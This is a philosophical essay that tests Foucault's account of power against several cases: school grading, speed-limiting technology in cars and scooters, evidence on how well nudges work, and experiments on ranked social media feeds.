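If the pupils don't know how lenient the teacher is, they revise because they fear failing. Foucault can easily count this as an exercise of power, because she has affected what they do on Sunday evening by setting a test with a pass mark. She doesn't have to fail anyone, just as a parent doesn't have to take away a weekend from a child who is home by eleven.

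If the pupils know she always finds the marks, the rule changes nothing they do. On Foucault's account, she is then not exercising power over them through the rule, so she has none. For Morriss and Lukes, she still has it. Suppose she quarrels with the head in June and fails six pupils to make a point. The pupils would rightly say that she could have done this all along. A description of the class in May that left this out would have missed something that mattered to them.

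Foucault has several replies. One is to count more things as exercises of power, such as the teacher announcing the test, opening the register or letting a rumour about her strictness go round. This accounts for the frightened class, but not for pupils who ignore the rule.

Another reply draws on the rest of Foucault's sentence about power existing only in action, which adds that power is also part of a field of possibilities "brought to bear upon permanent structures". In the teacher's case these structures might be the exam regulations, the head's duty to back her and the universities that read her marks, all of which were in place in May. Foucault can therefore explain how she was able to fail six pupils in June without saying that she had power over them in May. On this reading he and Morriss agree about the facts but use "power" for different parts of them. But Foucault barely says what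 a permanent structure is, and most of what the pupils needed to know in May was about those structures.

Another reply is that the comparison with the vase doesn't hold. Menge, in *The role of power in social explanation*, argues that a general theory of power can explain things only if it identifies a stable causal capacity, one that doesn't depend on the peculiarities of a social setting. Menge finds that attempts to base such a capacity on the ability to use force, access to resources or collective acceptance all fail. A vase stays just as fragile when someone moves it to another shelf, but if the teacher moves to a school where nobody reads her marks, she can no longer harm her pupils with them.

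But some abilities depend on their surroundings. A key can open a door only because the lock matches it, and it keeps that ability while it hangs on a hook. The teacher's ability may likewise depend on the regulations and exist before she uses it. Menge's argument therefore does little to show that power exists only in action. It better supports Foucault's habit of starting with the particular arrangement, because "she has power" explains little until someone says what the regulations are and who follows them.

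Foucault himself relies on unused abilities. His free subject is someone who could act otherwise, so a prisoner who talks must have been able to keep silent. He also says that when a struggle ends, it is replaced by stable mechanisms through which one "can direct" the conduct of others with reasonable certainty, which again describes an ability. If he accepts an unused ability to resist, he has no good reason to deny an unused ability to govern.

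The objection therefore succeeds, at least against a literal reading of Foucault's later claim that power exists only when it is put into action. It also fits *Panopticism* better than that claim does, since Foucault wrote there that perfecting power should tend to make its "actual exercise unnecessary". He could answer that the tower affects the prisoners even while the inspector is asleep. But then "exercise" has to include the lasting effects of what the builders and the director did earlier, and the claim rules out much less than it seems to.

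Foucault's claim that nobody possesses power still holds, because the teacher can have an unused ability that comes with her post without owning it as she owns her bicycle. Parietti similarly treats power as a condition under which people can do things, rather than a thing to be observed, and so places it in the category of possibility. But he insists that one must settle what power is before explaining how it works, an order Foucault wanted to reverse.

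### What makes a grade count

The teacher's marks matter because other people use them. The philosopher Thomas Wartenberg built an account of power on such observations, and Tanabe (1998) adapts it in *Social Power and Education*. In this account, one agent has power over another to the extent that it controls the other's social situation, meaning the courses of action available to them. This is close to Foucault's field of possible action. Tanabe divides the social situation into a person's circumstances, such as money, and the person's own assessment of them. Someone who wrongly believes he has lost his savings won't book a holiday, though he could afford one.

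A grade affects both the options open to a pupil and how he sees himself. University admissions staff select applicants partly by their marks, so a teacher who gives a pupil a C rules out some universities for him. Tanabe describes this as a subtle form of cooperation between teachers and admissions staff, who may never have met. Employers who ask for exam results also take part. A boy whose grades lead him to think of himself as "only a 'C' student" may never apply to a prestigious university, even one that would have taken him.

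Tanabe's account explains how the teacher can have power without doing anything unusual. She doesn't have to threaten pupils to stop them speaking out of turn, because they know that she grades their participation. It also explains why a substitute teacher has a harder time. She stands at the same desk and gives the same instructions, but if her marks don't go into the record, nobody outside the room will act on them. And if universities replaced school grades with their own entrance test, the regular teacher would lose much of her power without changing anything she does.

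On Wartenberg's approach, the teacher has power over the pupil, so Foucault's warning against looking for a holder of power seems too strong here. But she has that power only while other people go on treating her marks as they do, which also fits Foucault's claim that power runs through networks.

"Control" may be too strong a word for what she does. The pupil can appeal, sit the exam again or find a university that cares more about his essay. Tanabe also counts fewer options as available than Foucault does. In one of Tanabe's examples, a parent has the money to travel but never thinks of it because a child is ill. Tanabe says that travel is then not among the parent's available courses of action, but by Foucault's test the parent could still go. The boy who never applies could also have applied, and Foucault would say that his grades acted on him but left him free. Tanabe's narrower idea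 of an available option shows better how much the boy has lost.

### Boundaries that nobody holds

Hayward stops looking for someone who holds power. In *De-Facing Power* (1998), a Yale dissertation that later became a book, she objects that political scientists usually picture power with a "face". They treat it as an instrument that powerful people use to alter what powerless people would otherwise do independently or authentically. She thinks this view relies on an untenable idea of freedom, because nobody acts independently in that way. She proposes thinking of power as a network of social boundaries, and supports this with a close study of two American state schools, one in a city and one in a wealthy suburb.

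The line between two school districts is an example of a boundary. It affects which teachers a child has, which subjects she can take and whom she sits next to. No teacher on either side drew it, and even teachers who dislike it have to work within it. Norms and identities, such as a shared belief about which children are "university material", can also be boundaries. They limit what people can do and who they can become, but also make other things possible.

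Hayward can therefore describe power even where nobody can be named in answer to Wartenberg's question, but her concept may then cover every social limit. When she turns to criticism in *Nobody to Shoot?*, she narrows it to structural limits on freedom that are significant, that fall unequally on people, and that people could remedy. Lukes replies that rules and norms never fully determine what anyone does. He reserves the word "power" for individual or collective agents who could make a difference.

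Their disagreement is clearest over housing. In many older American cities, poor people and members of racially oppressed groups struggle to find decent, affordable homes. Some of this is due to landlords who turn them away because of their race and to officials who bend the law. Lukes also includes officials who aren't corrupt but make routine decisions that they could have made differently. For Lukes, all of these people are "powerful because responsible", even if they never saw the problem as a problem. The rest results from thousands of renters, buyers and lenders acting for their own reasons, none of whom can direct the outcome. Lukes calls this part structural and says it isn't power. Hayward answers that it too comes from human arrangements and that people can often change it.

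Two families might be unable to rent in a neighbourhood for different reasons. A landlord turns the first away because of their race. The second can't afford the rent, which has risen because so many people want to live there. Lukes counts only the first case as power, while Hayward counts both. She is right that the second family's difficulty matters just as much to them and that a city might do something about it. Lukes is right that the landlord has done something to the first family that nobody did to the second. One can keep this distinction without building it into the definition of power, by asking separately what limits people and who is to blame.

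The phrase "powerful because responsible" is also misleading because it puts responsibility before power. Lukes identifies the responsible officials by asking who could have made a difference by acting otherwise. Their ability to make a difference is a reason both to call them powerful and to hold them responsible. If their power consisted in being responsible, it could not also explain why they are responsible.

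### Who answers for it

Both sides of the dispute in *Nobody to Shoot?* distinguish moral responsibility, which concerns who deserves blame or praise, from political responsibility for outcomes to which many people contribute without any of them necessarily being at fault. Lukes notes that moral judgements mostly concern what someone did, while political ones also concern who could improve matters in future. The city council may therefore be responsible for doing something about the second family's rent even if nobody is to blame for it.

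Responsibility for an unfair C is harder to assign. The teacher is responsible for the mark, and the university is responsible for treating a C as a reason to reject the boy. Either could have left him better off by acting differently. An admissions clerk who applies a fixed cut-off can't change what happens to him, but the committee that set the cut-off could have. Tanabe's account of cooperation divides responsibility among several people, each of whom may feel that someone else made the real decision.

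The inspector in the Panopticon has considerable power over a prisoner he decides to report. He is answerable for that decision, even if he is tempted to say that his part doesn't matter because anyone can sit in the tower. By Lukes's test, he may have little power over the system, since if he resigned, a servant would take his place and the prisoners would go on watching themselves. The director can change the penalties, and whoever pays for the prison can close it.

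Foucault gives little help in deciding between such people. Hayward and Lukes complain that his followers have yet to explain coherently on what grounds one might criticise a particular power relation. Foucault does describe where criticism tends to begin. In struggles over medicine, psychiatry or the family, he writes, people go after the "immediate enemy" and not the "chief enemy", because they attack the power that acts on them most closely. This is often sensible, since they can see what that power is doing. But the nearest person may be able to change very little. A pupil angry about his C will start with his teacher, who can raise the mark but has no say in how the university uses it.

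## Steering or removing a choice: the car that limits speed

A pupil can dispute an unfair C with the teacher, but a driver whose dashboard starts beeping at 54 km/h in a 50 zone has nobody in the car to argue with. Officials in Brussels required the warning, engineers at the manufacturer chose the sound, and a camera behind the windscreen detected the sign.

The equipment is called intelligent speed assistance. The European Union has required it in new models since July 2022 and in every new car sold since July 2024, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. The car works out the limit from a camera, map data, roadside signals or some combination of these. It is a good test of Foucault's distinction because manufacturers may choose among several kinds of feedback, from a sound to an automatic cut in engine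 power, and the driver can refuse all of them with some inconvenience. A speed cap with no override, which a rental company might build into its scooters, goes further because the rider cannot refuse it.

### From a beep to a cut in engine power

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules. Every car must display the limit at least while the driver is exceeding it. Manufacturers also choose from four kinds of feedback.

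In the mildest kind, the display flashes and the driver hears a sound. At a steady speed slightly over the limit, the sound starts after six seconds, and at 30 per cent or more over the limit it starts after three. It must stop within five seconds, because the Commission wanted to limit annoyance. In the second kind, the accelerator pedal vibrates or pushes back in place of the sound, for at most twelve seconds. The third kind has no flashing display. The pedal starts to push back within a second and a half of the driver passing the limit, and may continue for up to twenty seconds.

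The fourth kind is speed control. Within a second and a half, the car starts to cut engine power, then settles at the limit or up to 5 km/h below it. Cars and vans may also brake. The driver can override this by pressing the accelerator harder, and the manufacturer is not allowed to make her floor it. Speed control then stays off until, for example, she drops back to the limit or enters a zone with a lower limit.

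She can also switch the whole system off. But it comes back on the next time she starts the car, so a driver who hates it has to switch it off on every journey.

Overrides matter because these systems make mistakes. To pass the official road test, a system must identify the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the total distance, and for at least 80 per cent on each of three types of road. A car that only just passes could have the wrong limit for 20 km of a 200 km drive. If its camera reads the 50 sign on a slip road while the driver is on the motorway, she needs to be able to override the limit. The manual must state that she remains responsible for keeping to the real one.

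Before the rules were final, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, asked the Commission to allow only two of the four kinds of system: speed control and a pedal that pushes back, each with a visual warning. It cited a survey by the carmakers' association ACEA, which found that drivers would be 90 per cent likely to switch off a system with sound warnings. The Commission allowed all four kinds. The ETSC had also wanted switching off to take several actions, so that drivers would not confuse it with a momentary override.

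A survey is weak evidence of what people do on the road. The Commission therefore also requires manufacturers to report how much people drive with the system on and off, and how much they observe or override the limit. It was to receive the combined figures at least every six months for two years from July 2024. Foucault counted the resistance that power provokes among its costs. Here, much of that resistance consists of drivers pressing a button to switch the system off, which these figures are meant to measure.

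### What refusing costs

A driver who ignores any of these devices still risks an ordinary speeding fine. The table lists only what the device itself adds.

| Device | What the driver or rider can still do | What refusing costs | Foucault's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and flashing display | Keep speeding, or switch it off | Up to five seconds of noise per warning | Power |
| Vibrating pedal and flashing display | Keep speeding, or switch it off | Up to twelve seconds of vibration | Power |
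| Pedal that pushes back | Press harder, or switch it off | More effort with the foot, for up to twenty seconds | Power, by physical means |
| Speed control with an override | Press harder, or switch it off | A brief loss of speed and a deliberate push | Power, once the driver can respond |
| Cap with no override | Go slower, stop, or use something else | Giving up the vehicle or the journey | Force as regards the higher speeds, and possibly power over what the person does instead |

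The pedal that pushes back is an example of power in Foucault's sense, even though it acts directly on the driver's foot, because she can still press through it and his list of what power does includes making something more difficult. The classification depends on the driver as well as the pedal. If most people could overcome the pedal's spring but a frail driver could not, the same pedal would be power over most people and force against the frail driver, at least with respect to speeding.

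Speed control is harder to classify because the car begins to slow before the driver has done anything. At that point the engineers are using what Foucault calls capacity, since their design acts on the engine. Once the car has slowed to 50, the driver can stay at that speed or press the accelerator to go faster. If she stays at 50, that is her own conduct, which the engineers have influenced.

But she may never have read the manual, and may believe the car can't go any faster. By Foucault's test she is still free to speed, because a harder push would have worked. She isn't free to speed on Tanabe's narrower idea of an available option, which depends partly on how people assess their own circumstances. An override does little to protect drivers from a wrong limit if they don't know about it.

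The rules also let a driver choose a stricter setting, in which she has to floor the pedal to override the car. If she selects it in the morning, she makes it harder for herself to speed home in the evening. She is then governing herself with a device that others designed to govern her, which fits Foucault's double use of "conduct".

### The capped scooter

A rental company might limit its scooters to 10 km/h along a seafront, using software that holds back the motor whenever a scooter is inside a mapped zone. Opening the throttle further doesn't make the scooter go faster, and the rider can't choose to speed and pay a fine. As far as riding at 20 km/h is concerned, this is force. The company acts on the motor and not on the rider's body, but a jailer who locks a cell also uses force without touching the prisoner.

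She has lost only one option, though, whereas the man in chains had lost nearly all of his. She can still ride slowly, get off and walk, take the street behind the seafront or complain to the company. The company may be counting on one of these responses. If it wants fewer scooters among the pedestrians, it can set the cap so low that most riders choose the street behind the seafront. It then exercises power over where they ride by forcibly limiting their speed.

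The choices that a speed cap leaves open may be worth a lot or very little. A court might tell a man with several speeding convictions that he can keep his licence only if he has a limiter fitted to his car. The order is an exercise of power, because he can give up driving or defy the court. Once a mechanic has fitted the limiter, it is force against him at any speed above its setting. He can still stop and get out, just as the scooter rider can get off. She would lose only a few minutes of her holiday. He may live 30 km from his job with no bus. Foucault's test classifies the two caps in the same way, although the man would lose far more by stopping.

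### The rules of the game

Three years before *The Subject and Power*, Foucault (1979) described a way of governing that changes people's surroundings and leaves their characters alone. He did so in a lecture on 21 March, later published in *The Birth of Biopolitics*, about how the American economists Gary Becker, George Stigler and Isaac Ehrlich analysed crime. He was setting out their reasoning and where it might lead, and didn't present it as his own programme.

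Foucault says these economists look at crime from the point of view of the person who may commit it. They treat a crime as any action that puts someone at risk of a penalty, so in this respect a traffic offence is no different from a premeditated murder. The offender is anybody who expects to gain from an action and accepts the risk of a loss. The authorities need only assume that he responds to some extent to gains and losses, as Ehrlich thought even people moved by love or hatred do. They don't need to know whether he is wicked or sick.

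Suppose the fine for speeding is €100 and the police catch one speeding trip in fifty. Speeding then costs a driver €2 a trip on average, so someone who would pay €5 to get home ten minutes earlier will speed. If the police put up more cameras and catch one trip in ten, the average cost rises to €10 and she slows down, even though she is no more patient or considerate than before.

Enforcement also costs money, and it costs more as offences become rarer. Foucault's example is a large store that loses 20 per cent of its turnover to theft. Reducing this to 10 per cent is easy, but getting below 5 per cent is very difficult, and below 2 per cent harder still. So these economists aim to limit crime rather than abolish it, asking, in Foucault's words, "what crime should we tolerate?" He contrasts this with Bentham, who hoped every individual would work out that no crime was worth the penalty.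 He thinks the newer approach leads away from a thoroughly disciplined society and towards one in which governments act on "the rules of the game rather than on the players". In his notes for the lecture, he adds that the framework around a person should be "loose enough for him to be able to play".

Speed assistance fits this description fairly well. It changes what speeding is like without trying to find out who the driver is. The Commission forbids the system to keep a continuous record of speeding, except what it needs to work or what other vehicle rules require. Unlike a prisoner in the Panopticon, a driver can ignore the beep knowing that the system won't normally store the incident.

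Changing the rules can also change the players, so the distinction between them is not sharp. Drivers who hear the same sound every day may start to slow down before it comes, and may eventually do so even in cars without the system. Foucault seems to have seen this difficulty, because his notes end by asking whether this way of governing deals with "natural subjects". If people learn to weigh gains and losses partly because others govern them through gains and losses, the economists can't treat that habit simply as a fact about human nature.

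### Penalties and missing options

The capped scooter also leaves the player alone, but it does more than change her gains and losses. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this kind of control, which works through the design of things, "technological management". Removing an option by design arguably differs in kind from penalising it.

A penalty applies to people who are able to break the rule. A driver taking a badly injured friend to hospital can decide that speeding is worth the fine. A police officer who stops her can wave her on, and if the officer doesn't, a court may excuse her or find that the sign was wrong. Several people therefore use their judgment before she has to pay. If the car caps its own speed, none of them has a decision to make. There is no offence to excuse, and nobody has to justify the limit in her case. She also earns no credit for keeping to the limit, since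 she could not have exceeded it.

A sceptic might answer that the difference is only one of degree. A €1 million fine would stop almost as many people as a cap does if every speeder were sure to get one. Few people object that bollards across a shopping street take away motorists' chance to decide for themselves not to drive through it. The pedestrians on the seafront also have good reason to want riders to be unable to speed, rather than to regret it afterwards.

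The case of the injured friend shows that some difference in kind remains between penalties and caps, because someone desperate enough will speed and pay even an enormous fine, but can't exceed a cap. But the difference concerns only one option, and a designer can remove it by adding an emergency release. Caps are also not necessarily worse than penalties. When a rule is clearly right, as a ban on riding fast through a crowd may be, little is lost by making it impossible to break. Caps are much more worrying when the rule may be wrong, since a car with no override would be dangerous if its limit were wrong for a tenth of its journey.

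Caps also remove an economic reason that Foucault gave for tolerating some offences. A store tolerates some theft because catching the last few thieves costs too much, but software that holds back a motor costs about the same whether it stops most speeding or all of it. A cap can eliminate one offence, as Bentham hoped to eliminate all of them, and the rider doesn't have to calculate anything. A city council then has to decide which limits deserve a cap instead of how much speeding to tolerate, and it has to decide before anyone rides through the zone.

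### How far nudges move people

Governments have also tried to influence people by changing their surroundings without forbidding anything. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this approach famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 article, describes a nudge as a change to the environment that makes a preferred option easier to select without closing off the others. Speed assistance that turns back on whenever the driver starts the car is a nudge because it changes the choice environment by making "on" the default.

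Nudges, like what Foucault described in 1979, leave the player alone, but they assume a different sort of player. The economists assume an offender who responds to gains and losses, so they would change the size of the fine. A default hardly changes what anyone gains or loses, because the driver can cancel it by pressing a button or two. If it works, it works on people who would not bother to press the button.

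Researchers disagree about how well nudges work. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Here d is the difference between the averages of the nudged and un-nudged groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people vary. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 puts the average nudged person ahead of about two thirds of those who weren't nudged.

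Published studies may make nudges look more effective than they are, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish results when a nudge worked than when it failed. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data using statistical models that estimate the missing results. The average effect fell to 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of about 52 per cent of people who were not nudged. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, reanalysed the data separately and also found an average close to zero.

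The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is blunter than its results. In their main analysis, the data favoured neither an average effect nor its absence. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.11, and the data were about three times as probable with an average effect as without one. For nudges that give people information, the average dropped from 0.25 to 0.00. For those that alter the structure of a choice, for instance by changing the default, it dropped from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of uncertainty from 0 to 0.43. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied a good deal, so some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

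Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post, emphasises this variation. Of the published estimates, 91 per cent are positive. Models that assume a symmetrical bell curve centred near zero imply that researchers didn't publish the missing negative results. But perhaps most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, in which case there were never many negative results to publish. The data can't settle which explanation is right. After allowing for selective publication, Replication Index puts the average of the positive results alone at 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. So an average of zero across all nudges wouldn't mean that nudges never work. But a government can't use the 0.37 figure to predict the effect of its next nudge, because it leaves out the nudges that backfired.

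The most extreme result in the collection comes from a cafeteria that served larger portions on some days than on others. Diners ate more on those days, with an enormous effect of 3.08. According to Replication Index, the number is so large because of how the researchers measured eating. Everyone who finished the main dish got the same score, so scores hardly varied, and dividing by that small variation inflated the result. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8, which is still large given that any diner could have left half the food on the plate. But a bigger portion may not be the same sort of thing as a reminder letter. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, object that averages across collections like this one combine results that can't sensibly be compared, and include some studies that don't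 test nudging at all.

Trials run by governments avoid part of the problem, because researchers can obtain all of them, including the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2020) collected 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such measures for public bodies. The trials covered 243 nudges and over 23 million people. Most of the nudges changed official letters and similar messages, for example by simplifying the wording or adding reminders or comparisons with what other people do. In one, a city sent residents a postcard encouraging them to bring their homes up to code. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports DellaVigna and Linos's comparison with trials in academic journals, where nudges raised the share of people who did what the sender wanted by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 in the government trials. DellaVigna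 and Linos attributed most of the gap to selective publication and to academic studies too small to detect modest effects.

An effect of 1.4 percentage points means 14 more people in every thousand act on the letter. That may be well worth having for a city that has to send the letter anyway. Stehlík (2025) reports in *Signal vs. Noise* that a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses and more than 1,600 studies found a small positive average effect, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias.

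Foucault's definition doesn't require power to be strong, and an average can't show how strong it is in a particular case. A nudge that moves some people one way and others the opposite way has acted on all of them, even if its average effect is zero. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that telling people about a nudge doesn't change whether it works, but that it matters whether they already wanted the option it favours, which suggests where the limits of nudges lie. If that holds on the road, a beep will help the driver who has drifted up to 54 without noticing. A driver who is late and knows her speed will probably ignore it, and slowing her down would take a stiffer pedal, a larger fine or a speed cap.

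## Arranging what people see: the ranked social media feed

A car's speeding alert beeps the same way for every driver of that model, but a ranked social media feed differs from person to person. Two sisters who follow the same accounts may open the app at the same moment and see different posts, because software has predicted what each of them is likely to do next. The company that runs the platform can affect how each sister spends the next half hour by putting several hundred posts in order, without telling her to read any of them.

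### From candidate posts to an order

Companies keep changing the details, but software usually builds a ranked feed in five steps:

1. It collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts she has never heard of.
2. A statistical model, trained on what people did with earlier posts, estimates how likely she is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it or report it.
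3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds the results to get a score.
4. It sorts the posts by score, often with adjustments such as spacing out several posts by the same person.
5. It records what she does with the posts she sees, and engineers use these records to train the model again.

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a company counts a like as 1 point, a reply as 10 and a report as minus 100. A user has a 4 per cent chance of liking a photo of her cousin's new kitchen and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying, so the photo scores 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. She has a 2 per cent chance of liking an angry post about parking charges, a 3 per cent chance of replying to it and a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it. That post scores 0.02 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.22, so it ranks above the photo. If the company then counts a reply as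 1 point, the photo scores 0.045 and the parking post −0.05, so the photo ranks higher, although the user's likely reactions haven't changed.

Because of the fifth step, her replies to parking posts also bring her more of them, which gives her more chances to reply.

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) had two feed tabs. "Following" showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. "For you", the default, added posts from other accounts and ranked them all together. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that several hundred users would have seen in each tab. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological tab and 933 in the ranked tab. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological tab and 11 per cent in the ranked tab, while political activists' share rose from about 22 to 27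 per cent.

### What the order changes for a user

The order of posts in a feed mainly affects what a user notices. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median participant in a 2024 experiment on X saw 94 posts a day. At that rate, a user will never reach the five-hundredth post unless she looks for it. The order also makes some actions easier. Suppose the feed puts a stranger's post about parking near the top and her cousin's post about a new kitchen far down. She can start arguing with the stranger in one tap, but to congratulate her cousin she has to think of her and search for her.

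When she posts something herself, the ranking affects how much response she gets. If a complaint about parking brings her forty replies and a picture of her allotment brings two likes, she may complain more often. The editor of the local newspaper faces the same incentive when he writes a headline.

A user with a ranked feed can still scroll further, search, visit her cousin's page, switch to a chronological tab if there is one, or put the phone away. So by Foucault's test, a company that ranks posts exercises power over its users without using force against them. If it deletes a post, it uses force with respect to reading that post, because nobody can read it there anymore. Moving the post to five-hundredth place only makes it harder to read. But a user won't scroll that far for a post she has never heard of. She is like the driver who doesn't know that pushing the pedal harder would override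 the car.

### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 US presidential election, researchers from universities and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some consenting users a feed with the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compares these users over three months with users who kept the normal ranked feed.

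The change reduced the time people spent on the platforms. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time there each day than the average monthly user in the United States. Those with the chronological feed spent only 37 per cent more, or about a fifth less time than the ranked group. Some of that time went to competitors. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that the chronological group spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok and 20 per cent more on YouTube.

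On Facebook, they also saw 15 per cent more political content and 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43 per cent fewer uncivil posts. Yet the researchers found no significant change in how far apart people stood on the issues, how much they disliked the other party or how much they knew about politics.

The academics who led the project, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they didn't know why. Three months may be too short, people had already used these platforms for years, and they have other sources of news. Iyer adds that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so many of the posts those friends shared had already been through the ranking.

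The trial also compared two arrangements of posts, neither of which shows what people would see if nobody arranged anything. A commentator in Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's* points out that Facebook collects posts from friends, pages and groups on the assumption that software will rank them. A list ordered only by time does not limit people who post constantly, so someone who posts forty times a day gets forty places in it.

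### Two trials without the company's help

Meta could not suppress the findings, but the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said the company had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Two later teams studied X without its cooperation.

Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that intercepted their "For you" feed. A large language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight. In one trial, with 727 participants, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds. In the other, with 529, it took hostile posts from other participants' feeds and inserted them at random places in the treated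 group's feeds. The treatment lasted a week in the summer of 2024, after three days in which the feeds were left unchanged.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw less of the hostile content ended up 2.11 points warmer than their control group (uncertainty range 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more of it ended up 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Science*, also reports a shift of more than 2 points, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

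The researchers equate these shifts with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. However, the true effects could be close to zero, and nobody checked whether they lasted beyond the day after the week-long trial. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference was no longer significant by the final survey.

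Nearly three quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying that users "basically" couldn't notice the re-ranking. Anyone who scrolled far enough still reached the demoted posts.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking. They randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological tab and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The main sample was 4,965 people in the United States, about a quarter of whom already used the chronological tab before the study.

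Among that quarter, moving to the ranked feed made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, compared with those who stayed on the chronological tab. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Neither their party loyalty nor their hostility to the other party changed significantly. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from one researcher's university, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities.

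Moving people the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, had no comparable effect on their opinions. The researchers' explanation is that people follow accounts they discover on the ranked feed and keep seeing those accounts' posts after moving to the chronological feed. By the end of the study, 11.7 per cent of those newly put on the ranked feed were following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

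The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen the chronological tab may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control over what they read. Most of the effect came from Republicans and Independents, so the ranking may have influenced people who were already inclined to agree.

### What a null result on attitudes means

Foucault's definition of power concerns what people do. A parent who gets a child home by eleven has exercised power even if the child's opinion of parties stays the same. In the Facebook and Instagram trials, people spent less time on the platforms once the ranking was removed. The ranking had therefore been affecting their conduct, even though the trials detected no effect on their political attitudes.

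If any change in how long people scroll counts as power, the claim that feeds exercise power is true but not very interesting. Someone who believes that feeds decide elections needs evidence about opinions or votes, not just figures about time. There is also some reason to take the X trial's null result seriously. About three times as many people took part in the comparison that switched the ranking off as in the one that switched it on, so an effect on opinion of the same size would probably have shown up.

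That null result doesn't show that the earlier ranking had no effect. If ranking works by introducing people to accounts that they then keep following, turning it off later won't undo its effect. Gauthier and colleagues note that trials in which people left Facebook altogether fit this explanation better. In 2018, deactivation reduced political polarisation. In 2020, it lowered Trump's reported net vote, but the effect didn't meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

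On X, Piccardi's team found the reverse of the pattern seen on Facebook and Instagram. Users' feelings towards the other party changed, but their likes, reposts and time on the platform showed no significant difference. Researchers who measure only conduct or only feelings can therefore miss an effect on the other.

All these trials also change the feed for only a few readers at a time, so the people who write posts keep writing for the ranked feed that everyone else sees. If ranking has led a newspaper editor to write angrier headlines, a participant with a chronological feed still sees them. The trials can't measure ranking's influence on what people write, which may matter more than its direct effect on readers.

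### Hypernudges

The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for a choice environment that software tailors to each person and keeps updating. An ordinary nudge is the same for everyone. A cafeteria that puts the salad in front of the lasagne does so for every customer, whatever they have already eaten.

Yeung describes three kinds of adjustment. When a person's behaviour changes, the software changes what she sees. It also sends data about her to the company, which can store it and use it for something else. And when trends change among all the other users, the software changes what she sees in response, so her feed tonight depends partly on what strangers watched this morning.

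She regards such nudges as far more powerful than the static kind. The trials support this only in part. A feed that constantly adjusts to a person should be best at whatever the company has told its engineers to improve, and on Facebook and Instagram the clearest effect was on time spent. The effects on opinion are modest by comparison, although nobody was necessarily trying to change opinions. Personalisation also doesn't guarantee a strong effect, because the software may guess wrongly about what a user wants and, for example, show someone toy trains for a month after they buy one present for a nephew.

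Yeung's worry about consent doesn't depend on how strong the effect is. A driver who leaves speed assistance on knows what it will do tomorrow, but a user who accepts a platform's terms when she joins can't know what her feed will look like in three years, because it depends on what she and millions of others do in the meantime.

### Acting on profiles instead of people

In 2013, the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns offered a more radical account. They use "algorithmic governmentality" to mean a way of governing in which institutions collect huge amounts of data, use software to find correlations in it, and use the resulting profiles to predict people's behavior and influence it in advance.

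Profiling may not fit Foucault's definition of power, which requires a free subject. Someone who sets a curfew addresses the child as a person who can understand it and break it. On Rouvroy and Berns's account, profiling addresses nobody. The software works with fragments of behaviour, such as a four-second pause over a photo, and with patterns across millions of people. It can alter a person's surroundings before she has formed any intention, and it needs neither her reasons nor her own idea of who she is. If Rouvroy and Berns are right, profiling bypasses the free subject, yet it doesn't look like force either, because nobody has physically touched her.

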